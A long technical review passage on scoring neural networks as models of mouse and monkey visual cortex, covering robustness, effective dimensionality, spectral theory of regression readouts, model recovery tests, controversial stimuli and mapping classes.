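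A shared task also does not guarantee that a model and a mouse develop similar features. In Nayebi and colleagues' maze experiment, the reward-trained visual system predicted mouse neurons worst. The competition's organisers could check whether the same happens with neurons recorded during the task itself by scoring one architecture after foraging training, after contrastive training and with no training.

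### Do robust agents predict mouse cortex better?

The competition grew out of a difference in robustness between mice and agents. In Schneider (2025), *Uncovering behavioral strategies*, mice and an agent with a two-layer visual network both learned the foraging task within a few hundred trials. When the scenery became noisy or ambiguous, the mice performed significantly better than the agent in most cases. If the mouse's visual features explain this difference, agents with similar features should also be more robust. The organisers therefore wanted to know whether robustness and neural predictivity develop together.

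Pham and colleagues conclude that a more robust model does not necessarily have a higher neural score. Their small network scored 95.4% on robustness and had the lowest of their ten neural scores, while most checkpoints of the large network scored 89–91% on robustness. But they compared only two designs, and the neural difference between them is small and uncertain.

The small network's two scores probably come from different sets of weights. The version with the neural score of 0.1451 had trained for 500,027 steps. The robustness winner trained for 1.4 million steps and then for another 350,000 with the gating module added.

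The robustness results show that an agent can improve without neural data. Rescaling the input raised the robustness score of the small network with gating from 91.8% to 95.4%. Pham and colleagues attribute this to the agent becoming less sensitive to changes in overall brightness. Mouse vision may well do something similar, but an engineer could add this step without knowing anything about mice. The team does not report whether rescaling also raised the neural score.

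Testing for a general relationship between the two measures would require many more networks. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel studied the equivalent question for human vision, using 144 models with varied architectures and training. They examined whether models closer to human vision are generally harder to fool with adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors), as earlier work had found for some models. The Mouse vs. AI organisers could do something similar on a smaller scale by plotting both scores for every eligible entry, ideally with only a few entries per team.

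A correlation would not establish causation, since a better training method could raise both scores independently. Li and colleagues tested causation more directly in *Learning from Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019). They recorded thousands of neurons in mouse visual cortex while the mice viewed natural images, and used predictive models to remove noise from the responses. From the denoised responses, they calculated how similarly the cortex responds to each pair of images. They then trained image classifiers with a penalty for differences between the similarities in an intermediate layer and those in the cortex.

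The resulting networks classified noisy images more accurately and resisted adversarial attacks better than ordinary and control networks. Making a network more like mouse cortex can therefore make it more robust, at least for image classification. The result does not show that a frozen network with a slightly higher predictivity score will be more robust, because Li and colleagues changed the network's features directly and matched similarities between images instead of fitting a readout. Researchers could test the idea on foraging by training the same agent with and without such a penalty and comparing the two in the hidden conditions. The organisers would have to run this experiment separately, because the ban on neural data keeps such agents out of the neural ranking.

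## How the dimensionality of a network's activations affects its score

When a network's activations vary along more dimensions, the linear readout has more independent features to combine. Such a network may predict mouse neurons better than one with lower-dimensional activations, even if neither has learned anything a mouse learns. The score therefore reflects both the dimensionality of the activations and how well they align with the neurons' responses.

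### Measuring dimensionality

The number of units in a layer is a poor measure of how varied its responses are, because many units can respond alike. If all 4,096 units in a layer rise and fall together, the readout has only one pattern to use. Kubilius and colleagues compared the best-scoring layers of many networks and found that having more than 1,000 features helped a little in monkey V4 (a correlation of 0.46), but the number of features had no significant relationship with scores in IT.

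A better measure starts from the principal components of the activations. The eigenspectrum is the list of variances along these components, from largest to smallest. Effective dimensionality, also called the participation ratio, condenses the list into one number:

ED = (Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ²

where vᵢ is the variance along component i. Suppose two networks each have a total variance of 10, spread over four components. If the first network's variances are 7, 1, 1 and 1, its effective dimensionality is 100/52, or 1.9. If the second network's are 4, 3, 2 and 1, it is 100/30, or 3.3. Four equal variances would give 4, and a single non-zero variance would give 1.

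### Two ways to reach the same score

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, worked out how the spectrum affects ridge regression. They measure the error, E, as a share of the total squared neural response, so it is 1 before any fitting and 0 for perfect predictions. With p training images, the expected error is a sum over the network's principal components:

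E(p) = Σ Wᵢ Eᵢ(p)

Wᵢ is the share of the neural response that lies along component i, and the shares add up to 1. Eᵢ(p) is the proportion of that share the readout still gets wrong after p images. It depends only on the spectrum, the penalty and the number of images. Rearranged slightly, the formula for it is

Eᵢ(p) = (1 − qᵢ)² / (1 − Σ qⱼ²/p), where qᵢ = p vᵢ / (p vᵢ + κ)

Here qᵢ is the fraction of component i that the readout learns. It has the same form as the shrinkage factor in ordinary ridge regression, with κ in place of the penalty λ. The value of κ comes from solving

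κ = λ + κ (Σ qᵢ)/p

κ is larger than the penalty the researchers chose because the components that the readout has not learned interfere with the others. If the penalty is close to zero and there are more components than images, the fractions qᵢ must add up to p. With 59 training images, a readout can then learn the equivalent of 59 components, and it learns the ones with the largest variances best.

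In this example, two networks have two components each, there are 100 training images, and the penalty is 99. These values make κ exactly 100 for both networks.

| | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variances | 9 and 0.11 | 1 and 1 |
| Effective dimensionality | 1.02 | 2 |
| Share of neural response | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Fraction learned | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The denominator in Eᵢ is above 0.99 for both networks, so it hardly matters. The errors are

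A: 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

B: 0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25

Network A scores well because most of the neural response lies along its strong component, which the readout learns almost completely. Nearly all its error comes from its weak component. Network B has no strong component, but the readout learns half of the response along each component. Canatar and colleagues therefore report two numbers alongside the error: the overall size of the error terms and how many components they are spread over.

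The tie holds only for 100 images. The same formula gives different winners for smaller and larger training sets:

| Training images | Error of A | Error of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The theory is less exact for very few images, but such reversals happen with real data. Canatar and colleagues compared several stages of ResNet18, a common image classifier, as predictors of monkey IT. One late stage had the lowest error with few training images and the highest with many.

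### Changing the score without changing the function

Suppose a single unit carries network A's weak component. An engineer could multiply that unit's activations by 9 and divide the next layer's weights on it by 9. The network's output would not change for any image, but the component's variance would rise from 0.11 to 9. With 100 images and the same penalty, the error would fall from 0.25 to 0.01.

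*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) demonstrates the effect on a real network, the vision transformer at the top of *Brain-Score*'s neural ranking. By changing its weights while keeping its function fixed, the researchers moved its IT score from 0.618 to 0.719. Much of that range came from tailoring the weights to particular images and recording sites. On images and sites that weren't used to choose the weights, the range was 0.039. Even so, two networks that compute the same function can have different scores, because the score depends partly on how a network encodes its features internally.

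### Variety and alignment in real networks

Canatar and colleagues tested their formula on 516 stages of 32 networks, using macaque recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT. The formula predicted the measured errors with an R² of 0.97 in V4 and IT and 0.90 in V1 and V2. The theory covers ridge regression, but ridge and the PLS method used by *Brain-Score* ranked the stages similarly.

They then separated the effects of variety and alignment by combining the variances from one network with the alignment shares, Wᵢ, from another. In IT, a ResNet-50 predicted better after training because its components lined up better with the neurons. The untrained network's variances fell off much faster, but replacing them with the trained network's variances made little difference to the error. In V1, the variances mattered more. Those from the first stage of a network gave lower errors than those from the last,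 whichever stage supplied the alignment shares.

*High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (Elmoznino and Bonner, 2024) compares the effective dimensionality of 568 layers from 46 convolutional networks with how well each layer predicted IT responses to 3,200 images of objects. Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted the neurons better. This was also true among versions of the same layer, which all have the same number of units, and separately among untrained, label-trained and self-supervised networks. The scores came from held-out images, so overfitting can't explain the relationship. It also appeared under RSA and in scans of human visual cortex, but was weaker in most other areas and absent in monkey V1.

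They also simulated brains and models as random selections from a shared pool of image features. If the models differ a lot in dimensionality and overlap with the brain at least moderately, the higher-dimensional ones predict better simply because they are more likely to include the features the brain uses. This happens even if the brain's own code has few dimensions.

Canatar and colleagues also measured effective dimensionality, using the same kind of IT data, and found no clear relationship with prediction error. The two studies treat position differently. Elmoznino and Bonner averaged each convolutional filter's output over the whole image before calculating a layer's dimensionality, which counts the kinds of features in the layer regardless of where they occur. When Canatar and colleagues did the same, they reproduced the relationship in IT. But regression on the averaged activations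 predicted neurons worse, so the averaging had discarded useful information.

*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) compared 224 models with the human brain. Elmoznino and Bonner report a second null result from an earlier version of this study, in which trained networks had higher effective dimensionality than untrained ones, but effective dimensionality did not correlate with predictivity among the trained networks. They reply that the study mixed convolutional networks, transformers and other designs, some of which rescale their activations in ways that change the spectrum without changing the variety of features. They advise against comparing effective dimensionality across very different architectures. This is a reasonable defence of their result, but it limits the result's use, because brain-model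 rankings usually mix architectures.

More recent work from Bonner's laboratory also counts against a simple rule that more dimensions are better. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) looked for dimensions shared by many networks with different designs. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the human brain. However, a few strong dimensions can dominate that measure, so predicting individual neurons might require more dimensions.

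### Does maximising the score teach anything about the brain?

The sharpest criticism of neural predictivity came from research on navigation. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire whenever an animal is at any of the places that form a hexagonal grid across its surroundings. Several groups had reported that networks develop similar units when trained on path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's own movements. A 2021 study led by Nayebi used such networks to predict the activity of neurons in mouse entorhinal cortex and concluded that the networks were excellent models of it.

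In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration. Most learned to track position, but few developed anything like grid cells. Clear grids appeared only when the researchers trained the networks to produce an output pattern that had been designed to create grids, and this pattern did not improve path integration. A high predictivity score had therefore lent support to the theory that path integration produces grid cells, even though most networks trained on path integration do not develop them.

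Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the networks scored well because they gave the regression a richer set of activations than rival models did. Among the entorhinal models, the score rose roughly with the logarithm of effective dimensionality, so each doubling of dimensionality added about the same amount to the score. Schaeffer and colleagues point to the same pattern in Elmoznino and Bonner's IT results and in another group's work on human hearing.

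In *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About the Brain?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues extended this into a general argument. They write that researchers never agreed on what makes a good model of the brain and adopted neural predictivity as a substitute. In their view, by selecting networks for high scores, the field has mostly rediscovered which activations suit linear regression. They call this a case of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Another version of the essay makes the same argument under a milder title, *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*.

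Sorscher, Ganguli and colleagues, who proposed one of the grid-cell theories, had already replied to the navigation work. They said their theory explained which training targets produce grids, and released code in which a simpler target produced a grid-like pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this pattern was square and disappeared when they changed details such as the learning rate, although the networks still tracked position well. This dispute is about where grid cells come from, and neither side's position would make the predictivity score good evidence for the theory.

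There is good evidence that scores reflect more than a rich set of activations. The random Fourier features, for example, predicted mouse visual cortex poorly despite their number. The swaps by Canatar and colleagues show that training improves IT predictions mainly through alignment, which depends on the particular neurons and is not a general property of regression. Elmoznino and Bonner also report that high-dimensional networks learn new categories of objects better, which could be a reason for a brain to have a high-dimensional code.

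But these replies do not show that a high score implies a shared mechanism, because different computations can also produce well-aligned components. Schaeffer and colleagues' claim that the field is "simply discovering" the biases of regression is too strong, but they are right that a score alone can't distinguish alignment from variety. One practical consequence, according to *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026), is that networks that predict neurons accurately vary dramatically in how well researchers can use them to design images that control those neurons.

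### The spectrum of mouse V1

Researchers can also compare a network's spectrum directly with the brain's. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) measured the spectrum of mouse V1 from about 10,000 neurons while awake mice saw 2,800 natural images at least twice each. Ordinary principal components would mix the response to the image with noise, so the team found the components from one set of showings and measured how much of the variation along each repeated in the other set. This averages out noise that differs between the two showings.

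"High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex" reports that the variance of mouse V1 responses along the nth principal component was proportional to 1/n. The pattern persisted for images altered to remove the similar power law in natural scenes, so V1 had not simply inherited it. The paper also argues that if the variances fell off more slowly, tiny changes in an image could cause large changes in the response. A 1/n spectrum would then be as spread out as it can be while the responses still vary smoothly with the image. Most of the variance is still in the first components, so the effective dimensionality of a 1/n spectrum over 2,800 components is only about 44.

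The result made a 1/n spectrum an attractive target for model design. The models that best predicted IT in Elmoznino and Bonner's study had spectra close to 1/n. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar spectrum in 166 macaque neurons. Networks trained to resist small changes to images matched that spectrum more closely and predicted the neurons better.

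The exact shape of the spectrum is less certain than it first seemed. In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Pospisil and Pillow (2024) used simulated data to show that Stringer and colleagues' method makes the spectrum look too flat, because noise tilts the estimated components away from the true ones. When they reanalysed the mouse recordings with a method that avoids this bias, two power laws fitted better than one. The variances fell slowly at first and then about 20% more steeply than 1/n. The first ten components carried about 30% of the variance. In the 2025 journal version, they conclude that the code has substantially fewer dimensions than the original study suggested.

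The estimate also depends on the number of images. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* points out that the original analysis found around 30 dimensions for sets of 32 images and around 1,000 for the set of 2,800. With the Allen data's 118 photographs, an analysis can find at most 117 dimensions after subtracting the average response, even if the cortex uses more.

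A perfect match between two spectra shows only that both systems divide their variance in the same proportions. The largest component could represent orientation in one and brightness in the other. In the example above, network A's error in predicting a neuron would be 0.01 if the neuron's responses lay entirely along the strong component and 0.82 if they lay entirely along the weak one, although the network's spectrum is the same in both cases. A mismatch is more informative because it shows that the two systems have different geometries, provided that researchers measured both with the same images and corrected for noise.

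### What to report beside a score

The first thing to report alongside the score is the network's eigenspectrum, calculated from the same images and features as the readout. The spectrum depends on the images used. In one ResNet-50 that Canatar and colleagues examined, the variances fell off more slowly with textures in the early stages and with objects in the late stages. Researchers should also say whether they averaged the features over positions, since whether effective dimensionality predicted anything in IT depended on that choice.

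A curve of the score against the number of components shows how many components a network needs to reach its final score. If one network needs ten and another needs several hundred, they match the neurons in different ways even if their final scores are equal. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* reports that trained networks generally differ most clearly from untrained ones when the readout can use only a few units. For the Mouse vs. AI competition, such a curve would also show how much the ranking depends on the unstated number of components.

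Papers should also report how the score changes with the number of training images. Nayebi and colleagues fitted their readouts to 59 photographs, and anyone could refit them to 15, 30 and 45 of them without new recordings. If two networks' curves cross or are still converging at 59, their order may change with a larger set of images.

The last addition is a control that uses the same number of random features with the same reduction and regression, since a linear readout from enough random features can recover many properties they were never trained to represent. Matching the number of features is not enough if their variances differ, so a stricter control would rescale an untrained network's components to match the trained network's variances, much as Canatar and colleagues did in their calculations. If the rescaled random features predicted mouse neurons as well as the trained network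 did, the trained network's score would not be evidence that it had learned features the mouse also uses.

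## Testing whether the score can identify the right model

Studies that rank networks often lead to the inference that the network that best predicts the cortex, among those tried, probably computes most like it. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (2018) warns that good prediction by a single model does little to constrain theory. Comparing several models is better, but only if a model that works like the brain usually gets the highest score. Researchers don't know how mouse cortex works, so they have to check this on a system they fully understand, such as an artificial network.

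### How a model recovery test works

In a model recovery test, one of the candidate networks takes the place of the brain. Researchers show it the images, record a sample of its units as if they were neurons, and ideally add realistic noise. They then score every candidate, including the network that produced the data. They repeat this many times, using each candidate in turn to produce the data. The recovery rate is the share of runs in which the network that produced the data scores highest. With N candidates, guessing would give a rate of 1/N.

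In this invented example, each of three networks produces the data ten times:

| Network that produced the data | A wins | B wins | C wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The true network wins 22 of 30 runs, a recovery rate of 73%, but the chance that a winner is the true network depends on which network wins. A also wins seven runs in which another network produced the data. If the three networks were equally plausible beforehand, a win for A would therefore be correct only 10 times in 17, or 59%, while a win for C would always be correct.

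Recovering the true network gets harder as the number of candidates grows. Suppose its expected score is 0.02 higher than every rival's, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.014. The true network would beat a single rival 84% of the time, but it would beat all nine rivals at once only about 48% of the time if there were nine. Halving the errors would raise these figures to 98% and about 88%.

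### Six networks without noise

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) ran the test with a linear readout in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. Like Conwell and colleagues, they used sparse random projections and ridge regression, but they chose the penalty by nested cross-validation.

The conditions were much better than in any recording, because the responses had no noise and the correct architecture was always among the candidates. For each layer of the target network, the researchers sampled 3,000 units and used 3,200 images of synthetic objects from the monkey experiments.

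The six candidates process images differently. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional, and CORnet-S adds recurrent connections, which feed activity back. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, which uses attention to combine information from distant parts of the image, and MLP-Mixer-B/16 does this with fully connected layers. Each target except the MLP-Mixer was a second copy of a candidate, trained on the same photographs from different initial weights. The MLP-Mixer target had the same weights as the MLP-Mixer candidate.

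The correct architecture had the highest median score for most target layers. But a wrong architecture scored higher for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. In one case, CORnet-S was the best match for ResNet18, which would have led a researcher who trusted the score to conclude wrongly that the target had recurrent connections. For other layers, the correct architecture's lead over some rivals was not statistically significant.

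Han and colleagues also tested centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is closely related to RSA and fits no readout. The correct architecture always scored highest on CKA, although some others came close. Its lead was clearer when the researchers included all the target's units instead of a sample.

They then removed the target's exact architecture from the candidates and tested whether the scores could at least distinguish convolution from attention. They compared how well 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers predicted two convolutional targets, VGG13 and ResNet34, and one transformer target, ViT-L/16. With regression, the two groups' average scores did not differ significantly for three layers of VGG13, six of ResNet34 and one of ViT-L/16. With CKA, they did not differ significantly for one, seven and seven layers, respectively. Even where the averages differed, scores varied so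 much within each group that comparing one convolutional network with one transformer could easily give the wrong answer.

The choice of images also mattered. To measure how well a score singles out the correct architecture, Han and colleagues used

identifiability = (correct − wrong) / (correct + wrong)

where "correct" is the correct architecture's score and "wrong" is the mean score of the others. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, give 0.14. Identifiability was lowest for images of texture and noise, which *Brain-Score* uses for V1 and V2. This was true even for early layers, the ones that researchers usually compare with those areas. Photographs from the web worked at least as well as the ImageNet photographs on which the networks had trained.

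Han and colleagues recommend more natural images for this reason. But the texture and noise set had only 135 images, while every other set had at least 3,000, so the number of images could explain part of the difference. That would be a problem for mouse studies, which use natural photographs but only 118 of them.

On real monkey recordings, very different architectures got nearly the same scores, with standard deviations of only 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT. AlexNet also predicted monkey cortex about as well as it predicted a second copy of AlexNet. The two targets are too different for a precise comparison, but monkey cortex is less similar to AlexNet than another AlexNet is. The absolute size of a score is therefore weak evidence about whether the architecture is right.

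### Recovery from simulated human judgements

In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) added realistic noise but simulated human behaviour instead of neurons. They started with THINGS odd-one-out, a dataset of millions of human judgements about photographs of 1,854 objects. In each trial, a person sees three photographs and picks the one that fits least well with the other two.

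To make a network produce such judgements, the researchers take the activations of its last representational layer and multiply them by a fitted matrix. For a layer of 1,024 units, the matrix has about a million weights. They then calculate the similarity, S, between each pair of transformed activations. The probability that the network picks image a from the images a, b and c is

P(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

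If b and c have a similarity of 2, a and b of 1, and a and c of 0, then with T = 1 the network picks a as the odd one out 67% of the time. A larger T makes its choices more random. Avitan and Golan chose T for each network so that its simulated answers varied as much as real people's answers, which match other people's majority choice 67.8% of the time.

The researchers fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human judgements. Each network then generated judgements about new sets of three images, and the researchers tested how well all 20 could predict them. They fitted a new matrix for every candidate, including the network that had generated the data, and tested the predictions on images left out of the fit. They ran 600 simulations for each of 18 dataset sizes, and later repeated the test with ten more candidates.

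| Training judgements | Candidates | Recovery rate | Rate from guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thousands | 20 | Below 20% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 20 | Below 50% | 5% |
| 4.2 million | 20 | Just below 80% | 5% |
| 4.2 million | 30 | About 70% | 3% |

With more data, the score identified the true network more often, but the rate levelled off. Networks with more units have more weights to fit, which might have given them an unfair advantage, so the researchers reduced every network to 500 principal components. This did not improve the rate. The score was also unreliable at identifying broader properties of the true network. With 30 candidates and the most data, the highest-scoring one had the same type of training as the true network about 74% of the time and the same type of architecture about 70% of the time.

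The errors were systematic. Like network A in the invented example, a ResNet-50 trained to match images with captions often scored highest on data that another network had produced. For four of the 20 networks, more than one other network typically predicted the data better than the network that had produced it. Networks were harder to identify as the source of the data if fitting them to the human judgements had greatly changed which images they represented as similar, or if their fitted activations had high effective dimensionality.

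Fitting the matrix made the networks predict people better but also made them harder to tell apart. Without any fitting, the networks predicted 43% of real human choices on average, and the best was 17 percentage points ahead of the worst. With the full matrix, the average rose to 55% and the gap shrank to nine points. In Avitan and Golan's simulations, more flexible maps likewise gave better predictions but identified the right network less often, so a researcher who chose a map only for its accuracy would choose the one least likely to identify the right network.

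### What carries over to neurons

These recovery rates don't apply directly to neural data, because each judgement is one choice among three images, while a recording provides a continuous response from each of many neurons. Avitan and Golan say that we can't infer from their results how severe the problem is for neural data, and that finding out will take simulations with realistic neural noise. There is still reason to expect some trade-off, because a linear readout also adjusts each candidate model's features to fit the data.

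In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of 35 vision models in pairs and asked whether models of the same family resembled each other more than models of different families. For each measure, they divided the difference between the average within-family and between-family similarity by the typical spread of the similarities. The result was 3.95 for RSA and 2.02 for linear predictivity, the lowest of the four measures tested. A same-family pair scored higher than a different-family pair about 93% of the time under RSA and 81% under linear predictivity.

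Wu and colleagues fitted their linear maps without a penalty and do not describe a test on held-out images, so their version is cruder than the mouse pipelines. They also point out that models from different families may in fact have similar representations. But *Integrated representational signatures strengthen specificity in brains and models* (2025) also found that linear predictivity separated brain regions less well than RSA did.

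The closest thing to a recovery test on mouse recordings uses RSA. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) treated V1 and five higher visual areas as models, using calcium-imaging data from each. They drew smaller datasets from one area and tested how well they could identify the source area. With all the data, they could reliably tell the areas apart. More mice, images, repeats and neurons each made the areas easier to distinguish.

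Mouse recordings contain enough information to distinguish some representations, but it is unclear whether a linear readout fitted to 59 images can distinguish candidate networks. Schütt and colleagues found that wrong assumptions about the measurements can produce consistent errors. They simulated brain scans from layers of AlexNet, with each measurement point averaging over many units. Some analyses that ignored this averaging systematically chose the wrong layer, an error that more data would not correct.

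### When the best predictor is the wrong model

The highest-scoring network is not necessarily the most brain-like. The most basic reason is that the right model may not be among the candidates. A simulation can include the right model, but no existing network works exactly like mouse cortex, and one of the candidates will still score highest. Avitan and Golan therefore consider success in a recovery test necessary but not sufficient for a reliable comparison. Han and colleagues cite a study of monkey IT in which a statistical model of face images best predicted responses to faces, even though some of its operations have no apparent equivalent in neurons.

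The fitted map can also hide differences between candidates, because it reweights and combines their features. An average score doesn't show which parts of the response each network predicts. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in human visual cortex by identifying which dimensions of the brain's response a model recovers.

Finally, the images may be too few or too similar to reveal the differences between models. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) showed this with a simulated zebrafish whose circuit the researchers knew. An automated search found models that predicted held-out data extremely well but failed on new kinds of stimuli, because they relied on statistical shortcuts instead of the circuit's mechanism. Building known features of the circuit into the models was enough to recover the mechanism. These models were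 trained on the simulated neural activity, while the networks in the mouse studies were frozen, but testing those networks only on ordinary held-out images could miss the same kind of error.

A poor score is often more informative than a high one. If a network predicts much worse than other networks even though the readout can weight its features freely, it probably lacks some of the features the neurons respond to, at least in a form that a weighted sum can use. The random Fourier features, for example, failed to predict mouse cortex. It is safe to reject a network only if the gap is large compared with the error across mice and images and doesn't close with more training images.

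High scores can also support a specific hypothesis when a whole group of models outscores the rest. Han and colleagues found that networks with known properties of V1 built in scored clearly higher than the others in predicting monkey V1. This is good evidence that those properties help to predict V1, but it doesn't establish that the rest of the network works like the brain.

### A recovery test for a mouse study

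Nayebi and colleagues' networks would be good candidates for a test at the scale of a mouse study, because they vary in architecture, training and image size. Researchers would not need new recordings:

1. Train a second copy of each candidate from different initial weights, so that no candidate can win by being identical to the target.
2. Show one copy the 118 photographs and sample as many of its units as there are neurons in the recordings, which is about 289 per area for the Neuropixels set.
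3. Divide these simulated neurons among five to eight simulated mice per area and give each one the reliability of a recorded neuron.
4. Run the original pipeline without changes, from the random splits of the images to the median over neurons.
5. Repeat with new samples of units and new noise, then do the same for every other network.

The amount of noise follows from the reliability formula. If a simulated neuron's true responses have variance V and its average over 50 showings should have reliability R, the noise in that average needs a variance of

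V × (1 − R) / R

The noise variance is 0.11V for R = 0.9 but 2.33V for R = 0.3. Some of the noise should be shared by all the neurons in a simulated mouse, because running and arousal affect many neurons at once. If the noise were all independent, errors would average out across neurons too easily, and the recovery rate would look too high.

Real neurons may not behave like single units of a network, so researchers should also try a version closer to Avitan and Golan's, in which they first fit each network to the real mouse data and then use its predictions, plus noise, as the simulated responses. If the two versions gave very different recovery rates, the result would depend on an assumption about neurons that the mouse data do not settle.

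The simulations would also show how large a lead has to be to favor one model over another. Nayebi and colleagues' contrastive AlexNet scored 1.26 points above the two-stream StreamNet with the same training. If wrong networks often won by that much in the simulations, the lead would be no reason to prefer AlexNet. Researchers could then remove the true architecture from the candidates and check whether the winner still had the same type of training as the true network. This test matters more for the mouse because the main finding there is about the type of training.

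Repeating the test with simulated responses to 500 or 2,000 photographs would show how many images a future experiment needs. Recording more neurons would make the median more stable but not improve any individual fit.

### Images that make models disagree

Researchers can also choose images that distinguish the candidate models better. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposed testing models on images designed to make their outputs differ. An image can't help researchers choose between two networks that predict the same response to it, however precisely they measure that response. If one network predicts strong firing and the other almost none, a few repeats of the image may be enough to show which prediction is closer.

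*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) tested the idea with model recovery, using simulated judgements of how different two faces look. Face pairs chosen to make the models' predictions differ identified the true model more often than random pairs did, especially when the judgements were noisy.

*Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used monkey neurons to compare an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version trained to resist small, misleading changes to images. With readouts fitted on 800 photographs, the two networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

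The researchers then chose the five most reliable recording sites and ten photographs. Using each network's readout, they altered every photograph in 11 steps meant to gradually raise or lower a site's firing, and showed the altered versions to the monkey the next day. The intended and actual changes in firing correlated at 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the ordinary one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The researchers also made images for which one network predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression, and only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the responses.

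These experiments show that two networks can differ greatly even when they predict responses to photographs equally well. They covered only two networks and a few sites in areas that respond to faces, so they don't show that robust networks are better models in general. Wang and colleagues explain that a readout's predictions for photographs depend mostly on the directions in which photographs vary, while altering an image to control a neuron relies on all the readout's weights, including those that photographs barely test. They also report that some networks that fail to control neurons can still predict which images made with other networks will succeed. Control and prediction on unusual images are therefore separate tests, and a study should report both.

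The simplest version for the mouse would select photographs instead of generating images. Researchers could fit each candidate's readouts to the 118 photographs, use them to predict responses to a large collection of new ones, and record responses to those on which the candidates disagree most. The disagreement has to be large compared with the noise. For a neuron whose split-half responses correlate at 0.8, the noise in an average over 50 showings has a standard deviation about 0.35 times that of the true responses, so a disagreement as large as one standard deviation of the true responses would be easy to detect. For a neuron with R = 0.3, the noise would be about 1.5 times as large as the signal, so the comparison would need many such neurons or images.

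With so few training images, two readouts may disagree because their weights are poorly estimated rather than because the networks differ. Researchers could refit the readouts on different halves of the training images and keep only the images on which the readouts disagree in the same way each time. They should also include some ordinary photographs, since a network that predicts better only on unusual images may not be the best model of how the cortex responds to what the mouse normally sees.

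Han and colleagues suggest designing images around a specific difference in computation. For example, a network with only local connections and one with dense connections should differ in whether changing one part of an image affects responses to distant parts. Experimenters could test this by changing one part of a picture while measuring neurons that respond to another. This could rule out a whole class of models, even if none of the candidates were the right one.

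## Using stricter maps and predicting in both directions

In Avitan and Golan's simulations, the more freely a fitted map could change a network's features, the less often the right network scored highest. Researchers can restrict the map so that a network can't score well just because the map reweights its features. They can also reverse the regression to test whether the neurons predict the network's units. Both changes make a high score harder to get, but that alone doesn't make the score more informative.

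### From one-to-one matching to nonlinear maps

The mapping class is the set of functions that researchers allow when they predict one system's responses from another's. One class is stricter than another if the looser class contains all of its functions and others besides. The main options run roughly from strict to loose:

| Mapping class | How it predicts a neuron |
| --- | --- |
| One-to-one matching | From a single unit, which no other neuron may use |
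| Soft matching | From one or a few similar units, with every unit used equally |
| Sparse regression | From a weighted sum in which most weights are zero |
| Ridge regression | From a weighted sum of all units, with a penalty on large weights |
| Nonlinear network | From any function of the units that the network can learn |

One-to-one matching needs as many units as neurons, and it can force bad pairs. *Convergent Learning* (2015) describes a case in which five of six filters in one network can be matched to their closest counterparts in a second network, but the sixth is then paired with an almost unrelated filter.

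Matching every neuron to its most similar unit avoids this, but tends to give wide layers higher scores. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives an example with two small networks that score 0 against each other. Both score 1, the maximum, against a third network with twice as many units, because the third network contains a match for every unit in the two small ones. With soft matching, each small network scores 0.5 against the third.

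Soft matching treats the problem as one of shipping goods. The neurons share a total supply of 1 equally, and the units share a total demand of 1 equally. The method finds the shipments, P, that maximise

score = Σ Pᵢⱼ × corr(neuron i, unit j)

Suppose there are two neurons and three units. Neuron 1 correlates at 0.9 with unit A, 0.6 with unit B and 0 with unit C. Neuron 2 correlates at 0 with A, 0.6 with B and 0.9 with C. Each neuron has 1/2 to send and each unit must receive 1/3. The best plan sends 1/3 from neuron 1 to A, 1/3 from neuron 2 to C, and the remaining 1/6 from each neuron to B:

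2 × (1/3 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.6) = 0.8

If each neuron were paired only with the unit that matches it best, the score would be 0.9. Soft matching has to use every unit, so unit B lowers the score.

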